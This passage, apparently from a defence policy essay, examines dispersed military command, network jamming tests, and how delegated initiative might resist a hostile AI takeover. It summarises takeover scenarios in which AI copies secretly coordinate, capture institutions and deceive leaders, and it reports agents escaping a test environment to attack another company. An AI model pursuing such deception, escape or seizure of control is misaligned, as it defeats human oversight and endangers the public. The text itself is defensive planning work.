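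Splitting a headquarters into small nodes helps more if the nodes can take over each other's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large post has a one-in-three chance of surviving a day of attacks, while each of five small nodes has an 80 per cent chance. The enemy will almost never destroy all five nodes, but all five will survive only about a third of the time, no better than the large post. If each node does a different job, the headquarters will usually lose at least one function. Giving every node a backup that can do the same job raises the chance of keeping all five functions to 82 per cent.

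Justin Lynch, who criticized the training centres for sparing command posts, doubts that being small and mobile is enough to protect them. Hickox's team could set up or pack up in about 30 minutes. The U.S. Army's *How Innovation Helps Cavalry Formations Solve Age-Old C2 Challenges* describes a cavalry squadron that did it in under 15. But a drone may strike within seconds of finding a target, so Lynch wants posts hidden in cities and underground. The Colorado exercise did little to show whether small, mobile posts would survive drone attacks. DefenseScoop saw one drone in two days, and none of the troops it spoke to at about a dozen sites reported having their own defences against drones.

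Dispersal also makes the staff more dependent on the network. If it fails, officers working miles apart can't keep talking as they could in one tent. Jamming that would once have cut a headquarters off from its units may now also cut its staff sections off from each other. Protection's *Targeted and Exposed* (2026), an Army bulletin article about protecting command posts, calls on commanders to let subordinates use their initiative without fear of reprisal. Scattered staff sections would need the same freedom.

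### How a shared picture affects delegation

Supporters of these systems argue that subordinates who know more can act on the commander's intent with less contact. Matei and Reed propose that units send large amounts of data upward and that AI condense it and send each commander only what they need. They cite research suggesting that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. *Meaningful Human Command* also presents the growing volume of data as a reason for armies to decentralize.

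The tests offer some support for this. Chad Nash, who leads work on NGC2 at an Army research centre, told DefenseScoop that soldiers had been using several sources, with different databases at different levels of secrecy. NGC2's software platforms instead share one data layer and one map service. A live map can give officers information that a statement of intent cannot. In the river-crossing example, the captain on the south bank did not know whether another unit had already closed the road, but could probably have found out with a working tablet.

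*Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) reports that Brigadier General Antwan Dunmyer, who directs the Army's mission command centre, watched both test divisions and was most struck by the increased confidence in their staffs. But this is an official's impression of his own army's project, and Matei and Reed offer a framework rather than measurements of units using it.

The captain would need fewer calls from the battalion commander but more contact with the network. After the link fails, the map shows only where everyone was at the last update, and it goes out of date like the shared picture in Lythgoe's account.

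Opponents worry that the same information will tempt superiors to direct small units themselves, as some Ukrainian generals with drone video have done. Matei and Reed acknowledge this danger and also cite a warning by Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that people who trust a usually reliable AI too much could end up taking direction from it. The new links also connect commanders in the field to higher levels. Ellis could join meetings in Washington from his armoured vehicle in Colorado, 1,500 miles away.

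Nobody seems to have measured how often American commanders give in to this temptation. The Army and the reporters who attended its exercises describe speed, reliability and connections, but not how often senior officers overruled junior ones. Earlier complaints about micromanagement in the Army make the concern plausible.

Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) provides more direct evidence of dependence on technology. It draws on interviews with the opposing force at the National Training Center, which jams visiting brigades with real equipment. Units are supposed to have primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. Most visiting units could find one that worked, but they might have to replace a live digital map with a crackling voice radio. Their commanders then struggled to keep up. Decisions slowed, and units moved without coordinating, so the opposing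 force could destroy them one at a time.

The opposing force has the same digital maps but does not rely on them. Its company-level commanders decide when to switch to a backup, and they act without waiting for approval or for technicians to restore the network. This supports delegated initiative, but the regiment also gets far more practice than visiting units because it fights eight to ten simulated battles a year on its home ground. The account also comes from the regiment's own officers, who were explaining their own success.

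Nobody compared the visitors with brigades from before digital maps, so the interviews do not show that the visitors had lost an older skill. At the July 2026 exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. They will probably give up the whiteboards as they get used to the tablets, unless their units regularly train without the network.

### When the network is absent or wrong

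A company that is cut off may keep some of its software as well as its weapons and last orders. The Army wants NGC2 to work with or without a cloud connection, so the company could in principle go on using applications and data stored on its own machines. The table is an inference from this design and assumes that the company's equipment works as intended.

| Function | Network absent | Network present but wrong |
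|---|---|---|
| Firing the company's own weapons | Continues | Continues, perhaps at the wrong target |
| Map of friendly units | Stops at the last update | Looks current but may show units in the wrong place |
| AI advice | Continues from stored data, if the software runs locally | Continues from false data |
| Artillery support | Available only through a backup link | Could hit friendly troops |
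| Orders from above | None arrive, so the company follows the intent | Some may be forged |
| Noticing the problem | Usually quick | May take a long time |

Under mission command, US soldiers' duty to depart from outdated orders starts when they lose contact with their commander, so they need to notice the loss. A dead radio makes it obvious. But if an enemy, perhaps a hostile AI, alters messages instead of blocking them, soldiers may believe they are still in contact and keep following orders. Under command by negation, where subordinates carry out their plans unless the commander objects, a forged refusal could also stop a sound plan.

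The Army has made its tests of lost connections steadily harder. According to the GAO, Army evaluators found NGC2's transport layer resilient in an exercise in January and February 2026, although the exercise did not stress it to full capacity. They left the question of how the data layer and the cloud work together over a poor connection for later events.

In May 2026, during an exercise called Ivy Mass, the Army tested NGC2 against jamming, space, GPS and cyber threats together for the first time. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*, the attackers had a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams. They simulated GPS jamming because of domestic restrictions.

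Engineers also fitted vehicles with a device that reproduces the effects of jamming on satellite and mobile-phone links. Feeney (2026) reports in *Emulating the invisible threat* that units submitted hundreds of reports of overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise. The soldiers evidently got much more practice, but the figure does not measure how often they failed.

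At Ivy Mass, partial jamming was especially effective. Soldiers who knew they were under attack used their equipment for detecting jammers, but when the attackers only degraded the signal, soldiers at first blamed their own equipment and spent time trying to fix it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, thought degrading the network helped his side more than shutting it down. Developers are working on algorithms that would help NGC2 users tell jamming from an ordinary fault.

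False information can reach a unit even when its connection works perfectly. At the National Training Center, the opposing force has used AI to copy visiting commanders' voices from online videos and issue fake orders. The opposing force's commander told Breaking Defense that the technique had worked in tests, but did not say how many soldiers obeyed. Axios reported that in recent tests of NGC2, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated that application. Isolation can protect the rest of the system, but a unit that relied on the application would have to manage without it during the investigation.

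The July exercise left several of these questions open. The organizers allowed more free play than in earlier experiments, simulated units added traffic to the network, and more than 100 assessors recorded the results. But *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the simulation team hoped to have a fuller model of jamming and other non-physical attacks ready for the next experiment. The Army declared NGC2 ready to extend on the day the article appeared.

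The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, has an entry for the Army's older command-post software but none for NGC2. The omission is unsurprising because the prototype had only just reached the test divisions when that fiscal year ended, but it means that most of the public evidence comes from the Army and visiting reporters.

Their accounts do not describe a battalion that worked for days with neither a headquarters nor a network, or a company whose AI tools gave wrong answers while everything appeared normal. Umpires could begin to study the second case by putting false positions on a company's map and timing how long its soldiers take to check them by voice radio or on foot.

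## Whether delegated initiative would work against a hostile AI

No army has fought an AI that was trying to take control from people, so the evidence on how resistance would go comes from written scenarios, tabletop exercises and comparisons with human wars. The scenarios differ on whether people could hold out, and they include little about who would command them.

### Dispersal as a defence

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, investigated with an engineer and a mathematician whether an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that they tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but possible. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it,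 persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed.

The team was interested only in extinction, so it did not study organized resistance or command. Dispersal could save the species even if no platoon survived intact. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. At that rate, an army division of 15,000 would have one or two survivors on average.

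*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of how superhuman AI might develop, has two endings, and in the darker one dispersal does not save anyone. An AI built by a fictional American company becomes a trusted adviser to the government and the armed forces, and secretly reaches an agreement with a rival Chinese AI. By 2029 leaders appear to be "still leading", but the AIs have captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people would not resist. The next year the two AIs' joint successor kills most of humanity within hours, and drones hunt down the rest, including sailors on submarines.

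In this story, the chain of command stays intact and gives orders that suit the AI. Subordinates therefore never get their usual signal to act alone, which is losing contact with their superiors. Norway's directive told officers to ignore a government in enemy hands, but officers in this story would not know that theirs was. The story does not describe how any surviving units are commanded.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their scenario one possible future among many, and compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Even in their scenario, the AI avoids an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still switch it off.

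*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argued that an AI could win without being cleverer than people. Karnofsky estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than 100 for every active and reserve member of the US armed forces. In his scenario, the copies would mostly behave well until they could strike together, as rebels often do. Meanwhile they would recruit human allies, threaten political leaders and keep the extent of the danger unclear. They would be most vulnerable early on, when people could still shut down the few sites that held most of the servers.

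Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the copies would cooperate against humanity. His essay describes how AIs might organize themselves but not how human forces would.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Vermeer's team accepts that an AI with all four capabilities could succeed, and the AI in *AI 2027* has roughly those capabilities by the time it attacks. An enemy that still needs human help would find scattered people hard to defeat, but one that doesn't need help can take its time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an AI could get that far before people stopped it, and whether defences could work if it did. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts its view with that of a RAND paper, which is more optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a superintelligence.

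### Exercises with the government intact

RAND has also put officials and analysts through a crisis of this kind, in a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency that it ran four times in 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin took over vehicles, robots and infrastructure, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the committee learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

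The participants found that the right response depended on who had attacked. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilize against it, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They did not think they could do both.

In one run, participants noted that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications and that they would need another way to communicate. But the committee kept meeting and still had a president to advise and agencies to direct, so the exercise provides no evidence about what a colonel or a power company would do if the committee were gone. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise in the same series that dealt with a different danger and led to proposals such as better biological surveillance.

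The measures that only a national government could take look unpromising anyway. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global Internet shutdown, and a specialized AI that would hunt the rogue one. He judged all three unlikely to be reliable. The pulses could also provoke a nuclear war, because other countries could not tell them from a first strike.

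Vermeer left out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks the strategies he excluded are probably critical to an overall response. Delegated initiative might help with these measures, because cut-off soldiers and civilians could take many of them themselves.

### Three levels of adversary

How much it would help depends on the AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Adding a milder level gives three adversaries:

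- A weak AI is about as skilled as human experts. It runs on other people's computers and depends on people for electricity, repairs and most physical work.
- A strong AI plans better than human experts and runs as a great many copies. It controls some factories, robots and weapons but still needs parts of the human economy.
- An overwhelming AI has its own industry and can maintain and defend itself without people.

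An AI might stay at one of the first two levels for some time. In *AI 2027*, an AI designs a successor that shares its goals, which is a difficult technical problem. In *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a rogue network of AI agents decides this is too risky and ends up in open conflict with humans while still at about human level.

In earlier wars, delegated initiative worked when most of the conditions in the table held. Nobody has tested the ratings, so they are inferences from those wars and the scenarios.

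| Condition | Weak AI | Strong AI | Overwhelming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate leaders survive | Nearly all do | Many do | Few, and not for long |
| They recognize the war and the enemy | Yes, but late | Perhaps, with a high risk of blaming another country | Perhaps never |
| They have authority, weapons and supplies that the enemy does not control | Mostly | Until stocks run out | Hardly |
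| They can trust their neighbours' messages | With simple checks | Mainly in person | Little, and it would not help much |
| Local action reaches something the enemy needs | Yes | Yes, in some places | No |
| The enemy tires or faces political cost | Its human helpers may | Its human helpers may | No |

### Surviving the attack and recognizing it

Junior leaders usually survive an attack on the top command because there are too many of them to be worth targeting. In 2022 Russia sent personal appeals to surrender only to Ukraine's generals, but an AI would have enough copies of itself to study every captain individually.

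Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyberattacks have seldom had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. The same shortage has probably protected small units, because enemies have had too few experts to locate all their commanders. But a hostile AI that located a captain would still need a weapon to kill them. A weak AI would have few weapons, and even a strong one would have to choose its targets.

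AI would also weaken the main argument for mission command, which is speed. At one stage of *AI 2027*, the AI's copies work at 60 times human speed. If a captain took an hour to make a decision, such an enemy could do two and a half days' worth of thinking in that time. Its trucks and robots would move no faster, so the AI's advantage would be smaller in a fight over a bridge than in a contest conducted through messages. Officers who were free to act on their own would still decide faster than those waiting for headquarters, but more slowly than the AI.

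Identifying the enemy may be harder than surviving its first attack. The Ukrainians who met Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv knew whom they were fighting. But when two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI later revealed that its own agents had done it, though an isolated battalion could not count on the developer to come forward.

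Wide delegation raises the risk that a commander will attack the wrong country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten isolated commanders have weapons that can reach another country, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking that country for the attacker and firing on it. The chance that at least one fires is 40 per cent. A hostile AI would have good reason to encourage such mistakes, since two human armies fighting each other would be too busy to resist it.

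Participants in RAND's exercise found a partial solution in what they called no-regret responses, which make sense whoever the attacker is. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Commanders could safely delegate many of these steps in advance, because a captain who blames the wrong enemy would still be right to isolate a compromised data centre.

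Warning signs would help too. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the intelligence services' method of indications and warning to loss of control of AI. An isolated unit would need signs that a sergeant could observe without a network, such as vehicles moving without drivers or a power station that no longer responds to its own staff.

Armed forces might not recognize an overwhelming AI as hostile until its final attack. In *AI 2027*, a few people see the danger years earlier, but others dismiss them. An officer who acted on such a suspicion would look like a mutineer and would have to persuade soldiers who saw a normal government and a booming economy.

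### Supplies and messages

A battalion can fire its rifles without permission or a network connection, but it also needs fuel, food, spare parts and medicine, and civilian companies manage these supplies by computer. In all four runs of RAND's exercise, participants expected the AI to have compromised critical infrastructure so badly that it might be hard to recover, and they wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

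A weak AI could disrupt deliveries, but people could still load trucks from a paper list. A strong AI that controlled ports and refineries could wait for the battalion's stocks to run out. The battalion would eventually depend on the support of local farmers and mechanics.

Units may also lack the authority to act against the AI. In *AI 2027*, senior officers overcome their discomfort and let the AI operate weapons without a human in the loop. A battalion under those officers might have weapons it could no longer decide to fire. Even a unit with ordinary rifles would need to know whether it may enter a private company's building and switch off the company's machines.

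Messages between units would be vulnerable too, because an AI could impersonate the captain of a neighbouring unit. It could also easily create the kind of suspicion that hurt leaderless groups in Powley and Nissen's experiment, since soldiers who discovered a few forgeries would have reason to doubt every genuine message.

Units could respond by relying less on messages and more on fixed boundaries and the last common plan. Messengers can carry the remaining messages, though slowly. Some messengers might be bribed or deceived, since Karnofsky and Vermeer both expect a hostile AI to have human helpers. A few such messengers would do little damage if each carried only one local message, but far more if they carried orders for a whole province.

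### Reaching something the enemy needs

Local resistance hurts an invader because defenders can attack the soldiers and supply trucks in their district. An AI may have nothing in a given district, or it may have a data centre there that it can do without. Whether local action works depends on how many data centres the AI uses and how fast it can replace them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI runs at 1,000 sites and people at each site act independently to shut it down. If they miss any, the AI doubles the number of sites it runs at every week until it is back to 1,000.

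| Chance of shutting down each site | Sites left on average | Chance that none is left | Time to recover from that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Practically zero | 3 weeks |
| 99% | 10 | Less than 0.01% | 7 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 10 weeks |

Scattered groups would be bad at eradicating the AI, which is like the attack that needs every unit. Weakening it is much easier, since even mediocre local efforts would temporarily remove nine-tenths of its capacity. Keeping sites closed is also important. If operators everywhere refused to reconnect their machines, the surviving copies would have fewer places to spread to, and the AI's recovery would take longer or fail.

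This is harder if the AI's sites are in many countries. If the 1,000 sites were spread evenly over 50 countries and one country did nothing, its 20 sites would be enough for the AI to recover in under six weeks, even if every other country succeeded completely. Local resistance can weaken such an enemy and gain time, but no battalion commander can solve this problem, so someone with international authority would have to use that time.

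A weak AI is vulnerable to this kind of resistance almost everywhere, because people own its computers and keep them running. A strong AI is vulnerable wherever it still needs human workers, power grids or spare parts. An overwhelming AI has moved what it needs out of reach. The last of Vermeer's four requirements, the ability to carry on without people, is therefore perhaps the most useful one for a resistance planner to consider. Until an AI has that ability, people can do serious damage just by stopping work for it.

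### Wearing the enemy down

Weaker forces often win by lasting until the enemy gives up. Iran did not need to defeat the US Navy in 2026, because the rising price of oil put pressure on American leaders. An AI would not face the same kind of pressure, since it has no voters and its destroyed copies leave no grieving families. The AI in *AI 2027* waits unusually long before attacking because it wants to be certain of success.

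Delay would also favor the AI. Guerrillas usually hope that delay will bring them recruits and foreign help, but an AI that can build factories and copy itself would grow stronger while an isolated battalion used up its fuel and batteries.

An AI that still depends on human helpers shares some of their weaknesses, though, because they can lose confidence, quarrel about what it promised them or become afraid of their neighbours. An overwhelming AI would not have these weaknesses because it does not depend on human helpers.

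People might also bargain with a hostile AI. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* treats kill switches, which would let people shut AI systems down, as a source of leverage. Threatening to use one works only if whoever makes the threat can also promise not to use the switch once the AI complies. Scattered units acting on their own authority can harm the AI, but they can't make that promise because nobody can bind all of them. Bargaining would therefore require some of the central authority that decapitation removes.

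Anyone who wanted to negotiate would also need to know the AI's goals. The rogue AI in RAND's exercise never communicated. The participants could only guess at its goals, and they asked for research into what might motivate such a system.

### An intent for an isolated battalion

Suppose a battalion of 600 soldiers is stationed in a district with a power station, a telephone exchange, a hospital and a data centre. It loses contact with its brigade, and the battalion commander opens an envelope containing a written intent for this situation.

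The most obvious purpose, to defeat the AI, would be useless. The battalion could destroy every computer in the district while copies in other countries carried on. The phrase is also too broad to guide anyone, like the German orders to destroy the enemy. A better intent would describe something that 600 people can achieve and check with their own eyes:

> An AI is trying to take control of the country. It runs in many places here and abroad, and we cannot destroy it from this district. Our purpose is to keep the people here alive and the machines they depend on under human control, so that the AI gains nothing from this district and a lawful government can return to it. Help the operators of the power station, the exchange and the data centre to cut their links to outside networks and run what they can by hand. Try to disconnect equipment before you destroy it. Keep the hospital supplied.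 Do not fire on other human forces unless they attack you, and do not strike targets in another country. Stay east of the river. Do not obey any order that comes over a network, even in my name. Any of the five people listed on the back can change or end these orders, but only in person. If none of them has come after 60 days, stop all attacks and keep protecting the people.

The commander would soon face questions that this intent answers only in part.

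| Situation | What the intent tells the commander |
|---|---|
| A radio message from the brigade orders the battalion to reconnect the data centre | Ignore it |
| The operators want to blow up the data centre | Disconnect it first, and destroy it only if that fails |
| Foreign troops cross the border and say that they too are fighting the AI | Do not fire first, but there is no guidance on whether to help them |
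| The AI offers medicine for the hospital in exchange for electricity | The two aims conflict, and the commander must choose |
| The data centre may be running software that defends other districts | No guidance |
| The AI may already have lost everywhere else | Wait for one of the five people |

In every run of RAND's exercise, some participants argued that people would probably need AI of their own to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A battalion that disconnected every data centre it could find might shut down that defence. Vermeer's test for electromagnetic pulses is whether they would do more harm to the AI than to people's ability to survive and respond. The same test would suit disconnecting data centres, but the commander would need to know what the machines were doing, and only the operators could say.

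Countries would also need to coordinate their statements of intent. If American and Chinese units both started seizing data centres and cutting cables near a shared facility or a disputed border, each might mistake the other's precautions for an attack. Participants in all four exercises thought they would need to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, and wanted a back channel for this before any crisis. Governments could use it to agree on matching instructions, so that soldiers on both sides knew the other army might disconnect its own networks and stay behind its own border.

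An enemy with many copies has another advantage over isolated battalions. The copies in *AI 2027* share a memory, so a trick that surprised one would be familiar to all the others. A battalion would learn only from its own experience and the occasional messenger. An AI that obtained the envelope's contents would also know how every battalion with the same orders was likely to behave. The intent should therefore be on paper and leave out details, such as hiding places and dates, that would help an enemy who read it.

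This intent could be quite useful against a weak AI, since the battalion would deny it a data centre and keep a district running until help arrived. Against a strong AI, its value would depend largely on whether enough other districts did the same within a few weeks. An overwhelming AI could bypass the district or take it later.

### Operators of power, telecoms and data centres

The battalion's most important task would be to help the civilian engineers and technicians who work in power stations and data centres. A rifle company can guard a power station, but it can't run one without its control network, and it probably wouldn't know which cable to unplug in a data centre. The people who work there could do both. They might also be the first to notice the attack, through unexplained network traffic or a machine that didn't respond to its controls.

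RAND's participants repeatedly encountered this dependence. They wanted to shut down selected robots, vehicles and infrastructure but did not know which were most at risk. They had no specific list of infrastructure to protect and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's broad sectors. They thought the government was poorly equipped to carry out the shutdowns and would need help from the companies that make and operate the systems, some of them abroad. The government would also need network owners to tell it what the AI was doing.

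Most of these conversations would have to happen during the attack, over networks that the AI might control. Giving operators authority in advance would avoid some of them. A shift supervisor at a data centre could hold written permission to disconnect the site if specified signs appeared and nobody with authority could confirm, face to face, that all was well. Some participants thought that shutdown switches might have to be physically built into the equipment, because an AI that had taken over a machine could ignore a command sent by software.

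Such permission carries the same kind of risk as pre-delegated nuclear authority, but the mistakes would be much less serious. If 1,000 supervisors each had a 1 per cent chance per year of disconnecting a site by mistake, they would cause about ten mistaken disconnections a year. That would be expensive, but operators could usually reconnect a site within hours or days. A power station or a hospital network would need stricter conditions, because people could die before anyone corrected the mistake.

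Operators also lack much of what makes mission command work in an army. They have no oath, no common doctrine and no rule that gives the senior person present authority over a neighbouring company's staff. A supervisor might reasonably fear dismissal or a lawsuit for shutting down customers' systems. A law that protected operators who acted in good faith would remove part of this fear. Regular drills would do more, since a supervisor who had practised disconnecting systems would know that the company really expected it in an emergency.

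State and local officials would have to fill some of the gaps. RAND's *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026) describes a wargame that tested how officials in California and their federal partners set priorities and shared scarce resources in a large emergency. The game did not involve AI, but the same format could test whether a county, a utility and a battalion can agree on who gets the last generator fuel when no federal partner responds.

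The public would act as well. In two of RAND's four exercises, participants disagreed about what civilians should do. Some suggested a form of civil defence in which people might destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others replied that vigilantes could wreck the equipment needed to end the crisis. Sweden could invite civilians to join the fighting in 1943 because everyone could recognize a German soldier, but people cannot tell by looking whether a server belongs to a hostile AI or to the local ambulance service.

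Soldiers and operators would therefore have to know each other beforehand. A stranger in uniform who demanded that a data centre's staff disconnect it might be acting on a commander's genuine intent or helping the AI. A supervisor who had met the battalion's officers at an earlier drill would at least recognize them.
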